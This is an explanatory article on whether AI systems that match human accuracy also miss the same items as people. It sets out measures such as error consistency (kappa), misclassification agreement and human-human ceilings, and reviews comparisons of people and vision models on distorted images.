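# Do AI systems that predict as accurately as people make the same mistakes?

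## The assumption that equal accuracy means similar mistakes

An AI system and a group of people can answer the same share of a test's questions correctly and still get different questions wrong. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and vision science compare their mistakes, partly to learn whether machines and people solve problems the same way, and partly because anyone who uses a system needs some idea of where it will fail. People have a fair idea of where other people fail, so when a system scores as well as a person, it is natural to expect it to fail in the same places.

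An *item* is one question, image or case that needs an answer, and a *solver* is a person or machine that gives one. A *test set* is a fixed collection of items with known right answers. *Accuracy* is the share of those items that a solver gets right. A *human baseline* is people's accuracy on the same test set. Phrases such as "human-level performance" refer to this baseline.

Most of these AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units with connections of varying strength between them. Training adjusts those strengths over many examples until the outputs come close to the right ones. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next, and it answers by making such predictions one after another. The best-known early success came in vision, as Wichmann and Geirhos recount in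 *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). In 2012 the network AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs and then sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 classes. For 16.4% of the new photographs, the true class was not among its top five guesses. Later networks brought that error rate below 1%.

### Ten misses out of a hundred

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 test items right. The ten items the model missed may be the same ten the person missed, or the two sets may overlap partly or not at all. Accuracy is 90% in every case, so equal scores don't show whether they missed the same items.

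The difference matters when a person checks the model's answers. If the lists don't overlap, the person knows the right answer to every item the model gets wrong and could catch all ten errors, but if the lists are identical, the check catches none. Raw agreement is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because the two solvers are both right on 80 items even when they share no errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, warn of this problem in comparisons on clear, undistorted images, where a model can look closely matched to people simply because neither makes many errors.

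The distinction dates back to at least 1964, when David Green, who studied how people detect faint sounds, argued for what he called "molecular" psychophysics. Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Suppose a listener has to judge whether each burst of noise contains a tone. A "molar" theory, in Green's terms, would predict how often she is right overall, such as three times in four, while a molecular theory would predict her answer to each particular burst. According to *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), Green wanted psychophysics to predict responses to single stimuli, and he expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare theories once the theories became good enough.

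A prediction can be more detailed than an accuracy score and still be molar, meaning that it pools results across items. For example, a table of how often people mistake cats for dogs combines all the cat pictures and doesn't show which ones people got wrong. Averages over many people also don't show who gave which answer. Geirhos and colleagues used Green's idea to compare image classifiers with people picture by picture. Their measure, error consistency, shows whether two solvers are right and wrong on the same items more often than expected by chance. Wichmann and Geirhos call molecular prediction, at the level of the single image, a much stricter requirement than matching human accuracy, and a model can match human accuracy without meeting it.

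### From equal scores to equal failures

The inference from equal accuracy to shared failure usually goes unstated. Written out, it takes four steps:

1. The system and people get the same share of items right.
2. Mistakes come from the difficulty of the items, and difficulty is the same for everyone, so the system and people miss the same items.
3. Missing the same items shows that they use the same strategy, that is, the same procedure for reaching an answer.
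4. Because they use the same strategy, they will also fail on the same inputs among those that the test left out.

**Step 1** is nearly plain counting for the machine, but measuring people takes more decisions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends having a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of specialists or schoolchildren would give a different baseline for the same test set.

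A recent benchmark of elementary tasks also shows how much the choice of items matters. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 prompts to four people, who worked with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad and had no calculator, search engine or AI. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time. The team then kept only prompts that at least three of the four people had solved and removed more after a quality audit, leaving 136. Human accuracy on those was 90.8%, higher only because the selection had changed. The selection also removed every prompt that two or more of the four people missed, so the final set contains no recorded failures that those people shared.

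One of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 91.2% on the finished benchmark. One could fairly write that it matches people on simple tasks, although the comparison is slightly inexact because the model also answered three reworded or redrawn variants of each prompt and the people did not. People usually make the assumption in step 1 when they see two similar scores in a results table and go from saying that a model is "as good as people" to saying that it is "like people".

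The argument depends mostly on **Step 2**, which school makes easy to believe. More pupils get long division wrong than addition, whichever class takes the test. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) formalizes this idea as the Ability Model, in which every solver has one level of ability, every item has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Standard methods for scoring exams use similar models. In the extreme case, each solver gets everything right up to some point on a single scale of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Equal accuracy then guarantees identical mistakes, because two solvers who each get 90 of 100 items right must both have failed on the hardest ten. If chance also affects the answers, their mistakes should still overlap, but only partly.

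The assumption is weak because it relies on a single scale of difficulty for both people and AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems as the share of people who got each one wrong, then gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard people found it. For a later experiment, they selected two groups of problems. People solved 78% of the first group and 23% of the second, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each.

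ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so its particular weaknesses are a poor guide to those of current systems. But the prompts that are hard for people still differ from those that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from 2026 and found that they averaged 89% accuracy on prompts that all four people had solved and 93% on prompts that one of the four had missed. If people and models found the same prompts hard, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is weak, though, because a split between four out of four and three out of four is a coarse measure of difficulty.

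People rely on step 2 when they decide what to hand over to a machine. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants predicted whether a solver would succeed on a given problem. They were less confident about problems that people find harder, whether the solver was another person or ChatGPT, though their confidence fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT. In the experiment with the two groups of problems, the best policy was to give the AI only those that people found hard. After 60 rounds of delegating and seeing the results, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything if it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the same system was presented as a neutral black box. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related pattern: people expected an AI agent's abilities in different areas to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

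Such expectations can do harm where mistakes are serious. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 human judgements of where a model would succeed, given what it had just got right or wrong. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people were also poor at predicting a language model's performance on one task from its performance on another, though they did this well for other people.

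People do not always penalize a machine for failing at something easy, though. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, others on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool. Bids fell from 27 cents to 21 as the number of failures rose, but did not differ significantly between easy failures (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents). Easy failures did lower what participants said they expected of AI, so people may hold the assumption without always acting on it.

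The same assumption matters when an AI system replaces a human reader. Suppose a clinic has two people read every scan, then replaces one of them with an equally accurate system. If the system misses the same scans that person would have missed, the clinic's overall error rate stays the same. If it misses different scans, the rate could rise or fall, depending on how much its misses overlap with those of the remaining reader. Equal accuracy cannot show whether neural networks judge information as people do. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, name medicine and law as fields where knowing this is crucial.

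**Step 3** infers a shared method from shared mistakes. A teacher who finds the same odd mistakes in two exam papers suspects a common source, and is often right. Vision scientists reason in a similar way when they propose neural networks as models of human sight. If a network gets the same pictures wrong as people do, perhaps it processes them in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues hold that similar errors are necessary for similar strategies but not sufficient, just as two sorting programs can follow different procedures and return identical lists. Very different solvers will also get the same item wrong if the photograph is too blurred to make out the object, or if the answer key is wrong.

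Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish two things a scientist may want from a model of human vision. A statistical model has to make correct predictions about people from its inputs, by any means, while a mechanistic model has to do so through parts and causes that correspond to something in the person. Shared errors are direct evidence of statistical success, but in Step 3 they are also taken as evidence of mechanistic success.

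Step 4 makes the argument useful because it extends the argument to new items. If two solvers follow the same procedure, they will make the same mistakes on those items. But a test set can only show that two procedures give the same answers on that test set. They may differ on the first unusual input.

Social scientists rely on this assumption when they use language models in place of human subjects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers treat the models as "silicon samples" that answer surveys and take part in experiments. The models save the most effort where no human data exist yet, but there researchers can't check whether a match on older studies carries over. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that predicting how people would respond to a new survey item or experiment used to require at least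 some human data. It considers using models to pre-test a design less risky, and argues that researchers should not accept behavioural results just because they look plausible. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), a study that makes claims about people must first show that the models' responses correspond to theirs, while a study of how AI behaves can learn from a mismatch.

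According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a simulation may reproduce some average results but still misrepresent particular identity groups or give less varied answers than real people do.

Safeguards also rely on step 4, though less deliberately. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give examples of safeguards against human error, such as rotating casino dealers, marking the limb before surgery and counting the instruments afterwards. These work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People tend to make them when tired or at the edge of their knowledge, and often admit to being unsure. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes lack these patterns and fall almost at random across subjects. They also note some similarities between models and people. Rewording a question can change a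 model's answer, as it can change people's answers to opinion polls, and some models, perhaps like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than its middle.

Schneier and Sanders's claim about randomness has held up only in part. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, on a benchmark where 58% of the prompts included an image, so failures do cluster by subject. Within a subject, failures were closer to random. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail a near copy of it, whereas a person who cannot do long division would tend to fail similar problems too.

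### Six senses of "fails in the same way"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "the same mistakes", which can mean at least six things:

- **Same error rate:** the solvers get the same share of items wrong.
- **Same items missed:** they are wrong on the same particular items.
- **Same wrong answers:** where both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.
- **Same ordering of difficulty:** if one ranks the items by how often people get them wrong, and again by how often models do, the two rankings agree.
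- **Same change when inputs change:** blurring the pictures or rewording the questions affects both in the same way.
- **Same cause:** the same feature of their strategies produces the mistakes.

A hypothetical test of ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options, illustrates the different ways mistakes can be similar, limited to those that a single set of answers can show. Wrong answers are in bold.

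| Item | Right answer | Person | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | **A** |
| 3 | A | **C** | **C** | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A | **C** |
| 6 | D | **B** | **A** | D |
| 7 | B | B | B | B |
| 8 | C | C | C | C |
| 9 | A | **D** | **B** | **D** |
| 10 | D | D | D | D |

All three solvers have the same error rate, three in ten. The person and Model P miss the same items: 3, 6 and 9. They pick the same wrong option on only one of those items, which is the average we would expect if both chose at random among the three wrong options. Model Q shares only one miss with the person, item 9, but gives the same wrong answer there. So two solvers can miss the same items for what seem to be different reasons, or miss mostly different items but give the same wrong answers on the items they both miss. A single shared miss proves nothing, and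 real comparisons need far more items. Xu and colleagues measure the two kinds of similarity separately, using error consistency for which items are missed and misclassification agreement for which wrong answers are given.

This table isn't enough to test the other senses of "the same mistakes." One column shows only which items were answered right or wrong, so ranking the items by difficulty requires results from many people or many attempts by the same model. Checking whether the mistakes stay the same when the inputs change requires a second test with altered inputs. Even unlimited extra columns couldn't establish that the mistakes have the same cause, because different procedures can produce identical results.

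Some of the senses imply others. Two solvers that give identical answers have the same error rate, miss the same items and give the same wrong answers. Two that miss exactly the same items must have the same error rate, but solvers with the same error rate can miss different items, as the person and Model Q do. Solvers can also give the same wrong answers on the items they both miss without having the same error rate or missing all the same items.

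A strong class and a weak class can rank the items identically by difficulty while one makes three times as many mistakes as the other, so a shared ordering does not imply a shared error rate. Even when the error rates are also equal, two individual solvers may miss different items. They would be certain to miss the same ones only under the extreme version of the Ability Model, which has no luck or lapses and a sharp cut-off in difficulty between the items a solver gets right and those they miss.

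Two solvers can be equally affected by a change in the pictures without making the same mistakes. For example, each may lose 20 points of accuracy on blurred pictures but get entirely different ones wrong. Xu and colleagues make the same point about human participants, who can show similar accuracy under distortion with either highly similar or entirely different errors. Conversely, two solvers that match perfectly on sharp pictures may still differ on blurred ones.

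Only sameness of cause comes close to implying all the other kinds of sameness. If two solvers followed exactly the same strategy, with no randomness, they would give the same answer to every input. But real solvers have lapses. Two people who read a sentence in the same way may still lose count of its capital letters at different points, and in Kelly and colleagues' final set, whenever one person missed a prompt, the other three solved it. That pattern is partly due to their selection rule, but it shows why a model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with people. A fairer standard is how much people agree with each other.

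## Measuring whether two solvers miss the same items

*Error overlap* is the share of items on which two solvers are both right or both wrong. It is high between any two accurate solvers, so it can't show on its own whether they tend to miss the same items. Geirhos and colleagues corrected it for chance with Cohen's kappa, a 1960 formula that researchers in psychology and medicine use to measure how far two raters agree. Cohen's kappa usually compares the answers themselves, but Geirhos and colleagues compared whether each answer was right or wrong, so the number of answer options makes no difference. The resulting measure, error consistency (κ), lets researchers compare a model's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other.

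### From overlap to κ

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, which is the fraction of items that both solvers got right or both got wrong.

Next comes the overlap to expect from *independent* solvers. Two solvers are independent if knowing that one of them missed an item is no help in guessing whether the other did. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, they will both be right on a share p1·p2 of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

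expected overlap = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

If two solvers make mistakes independently and each gets half the items right, they will on average both be right or both be wrong on 50% of the items. If each gets 95% right, this overlap rises to 90.5%, even though their mistakes are still unrelated.

Finally, κ expresses the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

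The person and the model each got 90 of 100 items right, so their expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their κ then depends only on how many of the ten items each missed are the same.

| Items both missed | Items both got right | Observed overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |

One shared miss gives a κ of zero because a model that misses a tenth of all items will, on average, miss one of the person's ten missed items by chance. A negative κ means that the solvers share fewer misses than chance would produce. It can't fall below −0.11 here, because two solvers who are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of the items. To reach −1, each solver would have to get exactly half the items right, with no item that both get right.

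All three solvers scored 70% in the previous section's ten-question test. The person and Model P missed the same three questions, so κ between them is 1. κ between the person and Model Q, who shared one miss, is 0.05.

Rearranging the formula also shows how κ relates to item difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) scored vision models against a group of people, using the share of the group that got each item right. It shows that the numerator is then twice the covariance between the model's results and the group's, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together across items. So κ is positive when the model tends to succeed where more people succeed. This makes it a fairly direct test of step 2 of the argument, which assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone.

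### κ as a share of copied results

To make κ easier to interpret, Klein and colleagues imagine that one solver copies from the other. On each item, the second solver copies the first one's result with a fixed probability. Otherwise it gets the item right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the first. They prove that κ then equals the probability of copying, so a κ of 0.44 corresponds to a 44% chance of copying on each item.

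With five shared misses out of ten, the model behaves as if it copied whether the person was right, though not the person's actual answer, on 44% of the items. It would copy about 4.4 of the person's ten misses and also miss about a tenth of the other 5.6 by chance, for a total of about five. Real models don't work this way, and many other processes would produce the same κ, so this interpretation describes how much the model and the person agree, not why they agree.

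The two numbers are equal only if the accuracies are. If they differ, κ is the copying probability multiplied by a factor

f = 2·p1(1 − p1) / (1 − expected overlap),

where p1 is the accuracy of the solver being copied. The factor depends on which solver that is. For a person at 75% and a model at 95%, a κ of 0.2 could mean that the model copies 15% of the person's results, or that the person copies 58% of the model's.

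This ambiguity disappears when the copied solver gets exactly half the items right, because f is then 1 whatever the other solver's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using items that people get right half the time when comparing several models of different accuracy with people. Then κ can be read as the share of human results that each model reproduces.

### When one solver is more accurate

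Even on such items, a very accurate model can't have a high κ with people. If people get 50% right and the model gets 95% right, κ cannot exceed 0.1, because the model misses far fewer items than people do.

If only one solver is perfect, the observed and expected overlap both equal the other solver's accuracy, so κ is zero however many mistakes the other solver makes. If both are perfect, there are no errors to compare, and κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

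Between these extremes, the gap in accuracy sets an upper limit. Suppose the person gets 75 of 100 items right and the model 95. The best match possible is for all five of the model's misses to fall among the person's 25. They still disagree on the other 20, so the observed overlap is at most 0.80. The expected overlap is 0.725, and κ can be no higher than 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27. The same calculation gives the limit for other models compared with this person:

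| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person at 75% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

A model can therefore look less human merely because it is more accurate. A model that scores 75% and shares 12 of its 25 misses with the person has a κ of 0.31. A second model that scores 95% and shares all five of its misses has a κ of 0.27. On κ alone, the first model looks closer to the person, although 13 of its 25 misses are on items the person got right.

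Researchers disagree about how much of this is an artefact. Klein and colleagues want κ to carry information beyond accuracy, and they warn that a model may score as less similar to people only because it is more accurate. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, consider the conflict more fundamental, because they expect a machine with superhuman accuracy to use image features that people don't use. That may often be true, but a model could also follow the same procedure as people with fewer lapses of attention, and its κ would then fall as its accuracy rose, even though its strategy hadn't changed.

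It is therefore better to compare solvers of similar accuracy, or at least to report both accuracies next to κ. Klein and colleagues also mention a proposal to rescale κ between its lowest and highest possible values. The 95% model above would then score a perfect 1, but based on only five misses.

### Same misses, different wrong answers

κ takes no account of what a solver answered when it was wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, illustrate the problem with two systems of nearly equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand, but κ treats the two alike.

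They proposed *misclassification agreement* to fill this gap. It measures how often two solvers gave the same wrong answer on the items they both missed, corrected for chance in the same way as κ. The agreement expected by chance is the fraction of these items on which one solver gave a particular answer, multiplied by the fraction on which the other gave it, summed over all possible answers.

Suppose a person and two models sort 100 photographs into 16 kinds of object. All three miss the same ten photographs, all of bears, so κ between the person and either model is 1. The person labels five of the bears "cat" and the other five "dog". Model R labels five "book" and five "chair". Model S also answers "cat" five times and "dog" five times, but its label differs from the person's on two of the photographs.

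| | κ with the person | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Misclassification agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Model S | 1 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 |

Something like this happens in real data, even between people. In a 2026 study, Xu and colleagues found that people shown very low-contrast photographs largely agreed on which ones they could recognize, but agreed much less on what they mistook the others for.

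A third measure, *class-level error divergence*, can compare solvers that saw different photographs. For each true class, such as bears, it calculates the share of a solver's mistakes that went to each wrong class. It then compares the two solvers' shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The final figure is an average over the classes, with more weight on those with more mistakes. Unlike κ, it is higher when the mistakes are less similar.

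In the bear example, the divergence is 0 because the person answered "cat" and "dog" as often as Model S did, even though they disagreed on two photographs. In Green's terms, the measure is molar. The advantage is that it works on older studies that published only tables of how often people confused one class with another, and it can compare mistakes on blurred pictures with mistakes on noisy ones.

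This measure needs plenty of mistakes, though. The raw divergence between the person and Model R is 1, but the usual calculation adds half a count to every class to avoid zeros. With only ten mistakes across 16 classes, this lowers the divergence to about 0.39, which makes two completely different sets of answers look fairly similar.

Misclassification agreement can also be too high on multiple-choice tests, because its chance correction uses only how often each answer appears and doesn't account for both solvers having missed the right one. With four options, two solvers guessing at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the chance rate used in the correction is only a quarter, so the measure comes out at 0.11 rather than 0. With 16 classes the discrepancy is negligible.

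Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a variant of κ that scores the answers themselves and avoids this problem. Two solvers agree on an item only if they give the same answer, right or wrong. For a test with k options, the agreement expected by chance is

p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (k − 1),

because two independent solvers who are both wrong will pick the same wrong option once in k − 1 times. The rest of the formula is the same as for κ, and with only two options the variant and κ are identical.

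On the ten-question test, the person and Model P missed the same three questions but gave the same wrong answer to only one of them, so their score drops from 1 to 0.58. The person and Model Q gave the same wrong answer to the one question they both missed, so their score rises from 0.05 to 0.17.

The variant, called CAPA, can also use the probability a model gives to each option, which matters when a model is nearly undecided. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. People normally give a single answer, which counts as a probability of 1, so this refinement is most useful for comparing language models with each other, which is what Goel and colleagues designed it for.

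### Agreement between people as the yardstick

People's lapses rule out perfect agreement, so researchers usually compare a model's κ with the *human-human ceiling*, the κ between two people.

Researchers give several people the same items, calculate κ for every pair of people and take the average. They then calculate κ between the model and each person, average those values too, and compare the two averages. Athreya and Malladi did this with ten people who had named objects from their black silhouettes. The 45 pairs had an average κ of 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. On these silhouettes, a model with an average κ of 0.45 would match people's errors nearly as well as people match each other's, even though 0.45 is well below the maximum of 1.

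People also agree more in some conditions than in others. Xu and colleagues allow for this by dividing a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. By that standard, a model that scores 0.20 where people reach 0.25 does better than one that scores 0.30 where people reach 0.60. They leave out images so distorted that people can only guess, because the ratio is useless when people don't agree with each other.

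Some experiments can't supply a ceiling because no two people judged the same item. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, each participant saw a different set of pictures, so each image had only one human response. The models' κ with these combined responses ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and *LAION-C* concludes that people and machines still behave quite differently. That may be right, but the data can't show how much of the shortfall from 1 is ordinary disagreement among people.

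The word "ceiling" is also a little misleading, because a model can exceed it. For example, if three people each miss 25 of 100 items, and 20 of these are the same for all three while the other five are each person's own slips, the κ between any two people is 0.73. A model that misses only the 20 shared items has a κ of 0.86 with each person. Its κ is higher because it disagrees with a person only on that person's five slips, while two people disagree on the slips of both.

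Wolff and colleagues calculated how much more closely a model could agree with people than people agree with each other on Model-vs-Human, a 2021 benchmark of distorted photographs that many later studies use. People's average κ with each other is 0.43, but an ideal set of answers, right 67% of the time, would reach 0.674 with them. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows a similar gap in essay marking, using a related statistic. Agreement between two human markers is generally lower than the highest agreement a program could reach, and the gap grows as the markers become less reliable.

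Athreya and Malladi checked their own data for a related bias by scoring each person against the other nine as a group. The average was 0.487, almost the same as for pairs. The two figures could hardly have differed much, because averaging the nine people before the comparison gives the same observed overlap as averaging afterwards. Every person in the comparison also still made slips of their own, so the similarity is weaker evidence against the bias than it seems. The individual scores are more informative than the average, with the most typical person scoring 0.616 against the rest. The best models in the study, at 0.54 to 0.59, were above the average pair of people but within the range of individuals.

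A ceiling also depends on the experiment used to measure it. Participants in Model-vs-Human saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues point out that participants given more time would make fewer mistakes, and that a larger share of those mistakes would be random lapses, which other people would not tend to make on the same pictures.

### How many items a comparison needs

In the 90-of-100 example, each additional shared miss raises κ by 0.11, and a few can easily occur by chance. Two independent solvers with ten misses each would share three or more about 6% of the time, which gives a κ of at least 0.22.

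Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They draw items at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the original size, and then recalculate κ. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Cohen's original formula for the interval was wrong, although many publications still use it.

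Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of solvers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that, with 400 items, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the whole difference between people and machines on Model-vs-Human. Intervals are wider when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With few items, estimates at those accuracies are also too low, because in some random draws one solver makes no mistakes, which gives a κ of zero.

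They recommend at least 1,000 items per solver and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. This doesn't quite fit their advice to choose items that people get right half the time. An accuracy of 50% makes κ easier to interpret when the models differ in accuracy, while 75% is closer to normal practice in psychophysics, where experimenters try to keep participants motivated without making the task too easy.

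Measuring misclassification agreement requires even more items, because it uses only the items both solvers get wrong. In a test of 1,000 items, two solvers whose errors are independent would both miss about ten items if each were 90% accurate, and about 62 if each were 75% accurate.

Many earlier comparisons fell well short of this standard and reported no intervals. Model-vs-Human tested 52 models against groups of typically four to six people, using 160 to 640 images per condition. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped its results, the main finding held: people agreed more with each other than any model agreed with them. The broad ranking of the models was also fairly stable. The original ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the resampled ones, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The exact order was less certain, because each model's interval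 overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

The same was true of Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and includes κ among its measures. One model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. This result is rougher because Klein and colleagues had to simulate the models' individual answers, which nobody had stored, using their copying model.

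Confidence intervals don't remove the effect of unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues note that pairs of people in Model-vs-Human tended to have closer accuracies than pairs of a person and a model, which favours the human pairs. This could explain part of the gap in agreement, but probably not all of it. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images shown to one model, its average accuracy fell to 72%, the same as people's, and its κ with people was 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people.

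## Which images people and vision models get wrong

Step 2 of the argument assumes that pictures that are hard for people are also hard for models. Researchers have tested this longest with pictures of everyday objects, because a person and a model can see the same picture and choose from the same list of answers.

### Brief pictures and sixteen categories

Most of these experiments use the same design. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Each person sat in a dark room and saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of random noise. They then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as airplane, bear, chair or knife, and guessed if they were unsure.

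The short exposure and the noise make the comparison fairer to the networks. Most networks pass an image through their layers once, but a brain can send signals back to earlier stages and refine its first impression while the image stays in view.

The researchers show the networks the same pictures they show people. Many of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 narrow classes, so the researchers combine, for example, the scores for all dog breeds into one score for "dog".

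When Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs in 2020, both got about 96% right, which left few mistakes to compare. To produce more mistakes without forcing everyone to guess, researchers add noise or blur, lower the contrast, reduce the picture to a line drawing, or fill in the object's outline with black.

This is a problem for testing step 2, which is about solvers of equal accuracy. An alteration may lower the accuracy of networks far more than that of people, or the reverse, and the resulting gap limits how high κ can be.

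### The first comparisons, picture by picture

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, macaque monkeys and neural networks on individual images. An altered picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the subject then chose which of two objects the picture had shown, according to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. All six network designs differed significantly from the primates.

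Much of an image's difficulty is common to people and monkeys, despite their different brains. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, a later study, reports a correlation of 0.77 between macaques' and people's performance across images, and 0.73 between marmosets' and people's. Two sets of human results from different experimental settings had a correlation of 0.90. These figures describe averages over many answers, so they aren't comparable with κ between individuals.

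In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people. They used 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The correct answer was the object whose shape was shown, so it would be "cat" for a picture with the outline of a cat and the surface pattern of a clock.

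They also tested CORnet-S, a network that feeds signals back into itself, as the brain does. Its designers had called it the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects. The comparison network was ResNet-50, a standard design without such feedback. On the cue-conflict images, the results were:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
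| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S and ResNet-50 missed mostly the same pictures, but they agreed with people only slightly more than would be expected by chance. The errors of any two participants were more alike than those of CORnet-S and any participant. AlexNet, from 2012, agreed with people a little more than either network did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

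That conclusion is sound, but κ is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the table. People got 78% of the cue-conflict images right on average, and ResNet-50 got 18%. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. These figures imply that a typical person was right on about 90% of the images that ResNet-50 got right, compared with 78% of all the images.

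On the line drawings the limit was even lower. People got 87% right and ResNet-50 got 14%, so κ could be at most about 0.05. It was almost certain to be near zero, whichever few drawings the network got right.

The accuracy gap is the better evidence of a different strategy, since a network that recognized objects as people do would not score 18%. But step 2 is about what happens when the accuracies match, which these images can't show. Accuracies were closer on the ordinary photographs, at about 96% for both people and networks, and the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people slightly less. That comparison included only two people, though, and they made few mistakes.

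The high κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because both got 18% right. This pair was also not unusual. The highest κ in the study, 0.793, was between two networks with different patterns of connections, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

### Texture and fine detail

Networks often answered with the texture on the cue-conflict images. Researchers measure this *texture bias* by how often a solver chooses the shape, counting only the images where it chooses either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50 chose it 21% of the time.

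In ordinary photographs this difference rarely matters. A cat's outline usually comes with a cat's fur, so relying on either gives the right answer. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason networks can agree with people on mildly altered pictures while using different features. If an experimenter separates shape from texture, the two methods give different answers.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether reducing a network's texture bias makes its errors more like people's. They used versions of a network trained partly or wholly on "stylized" photographs, in which the style of a painting replaces the original texture, so texture is a poor guide to the object.

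| Share of shape choices | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 21% | 0.068 |
| 35% | 0.098 |
| 81% | 0.195 |

The trend is clear, but part of it comes from how the test is scored. The shape counts as the right answer, so a network that chooses the shape more often also tends to be more accurate, which raises the maximum possible κ. Even the best of these networks stayed well below the κ of 0.331 between people.

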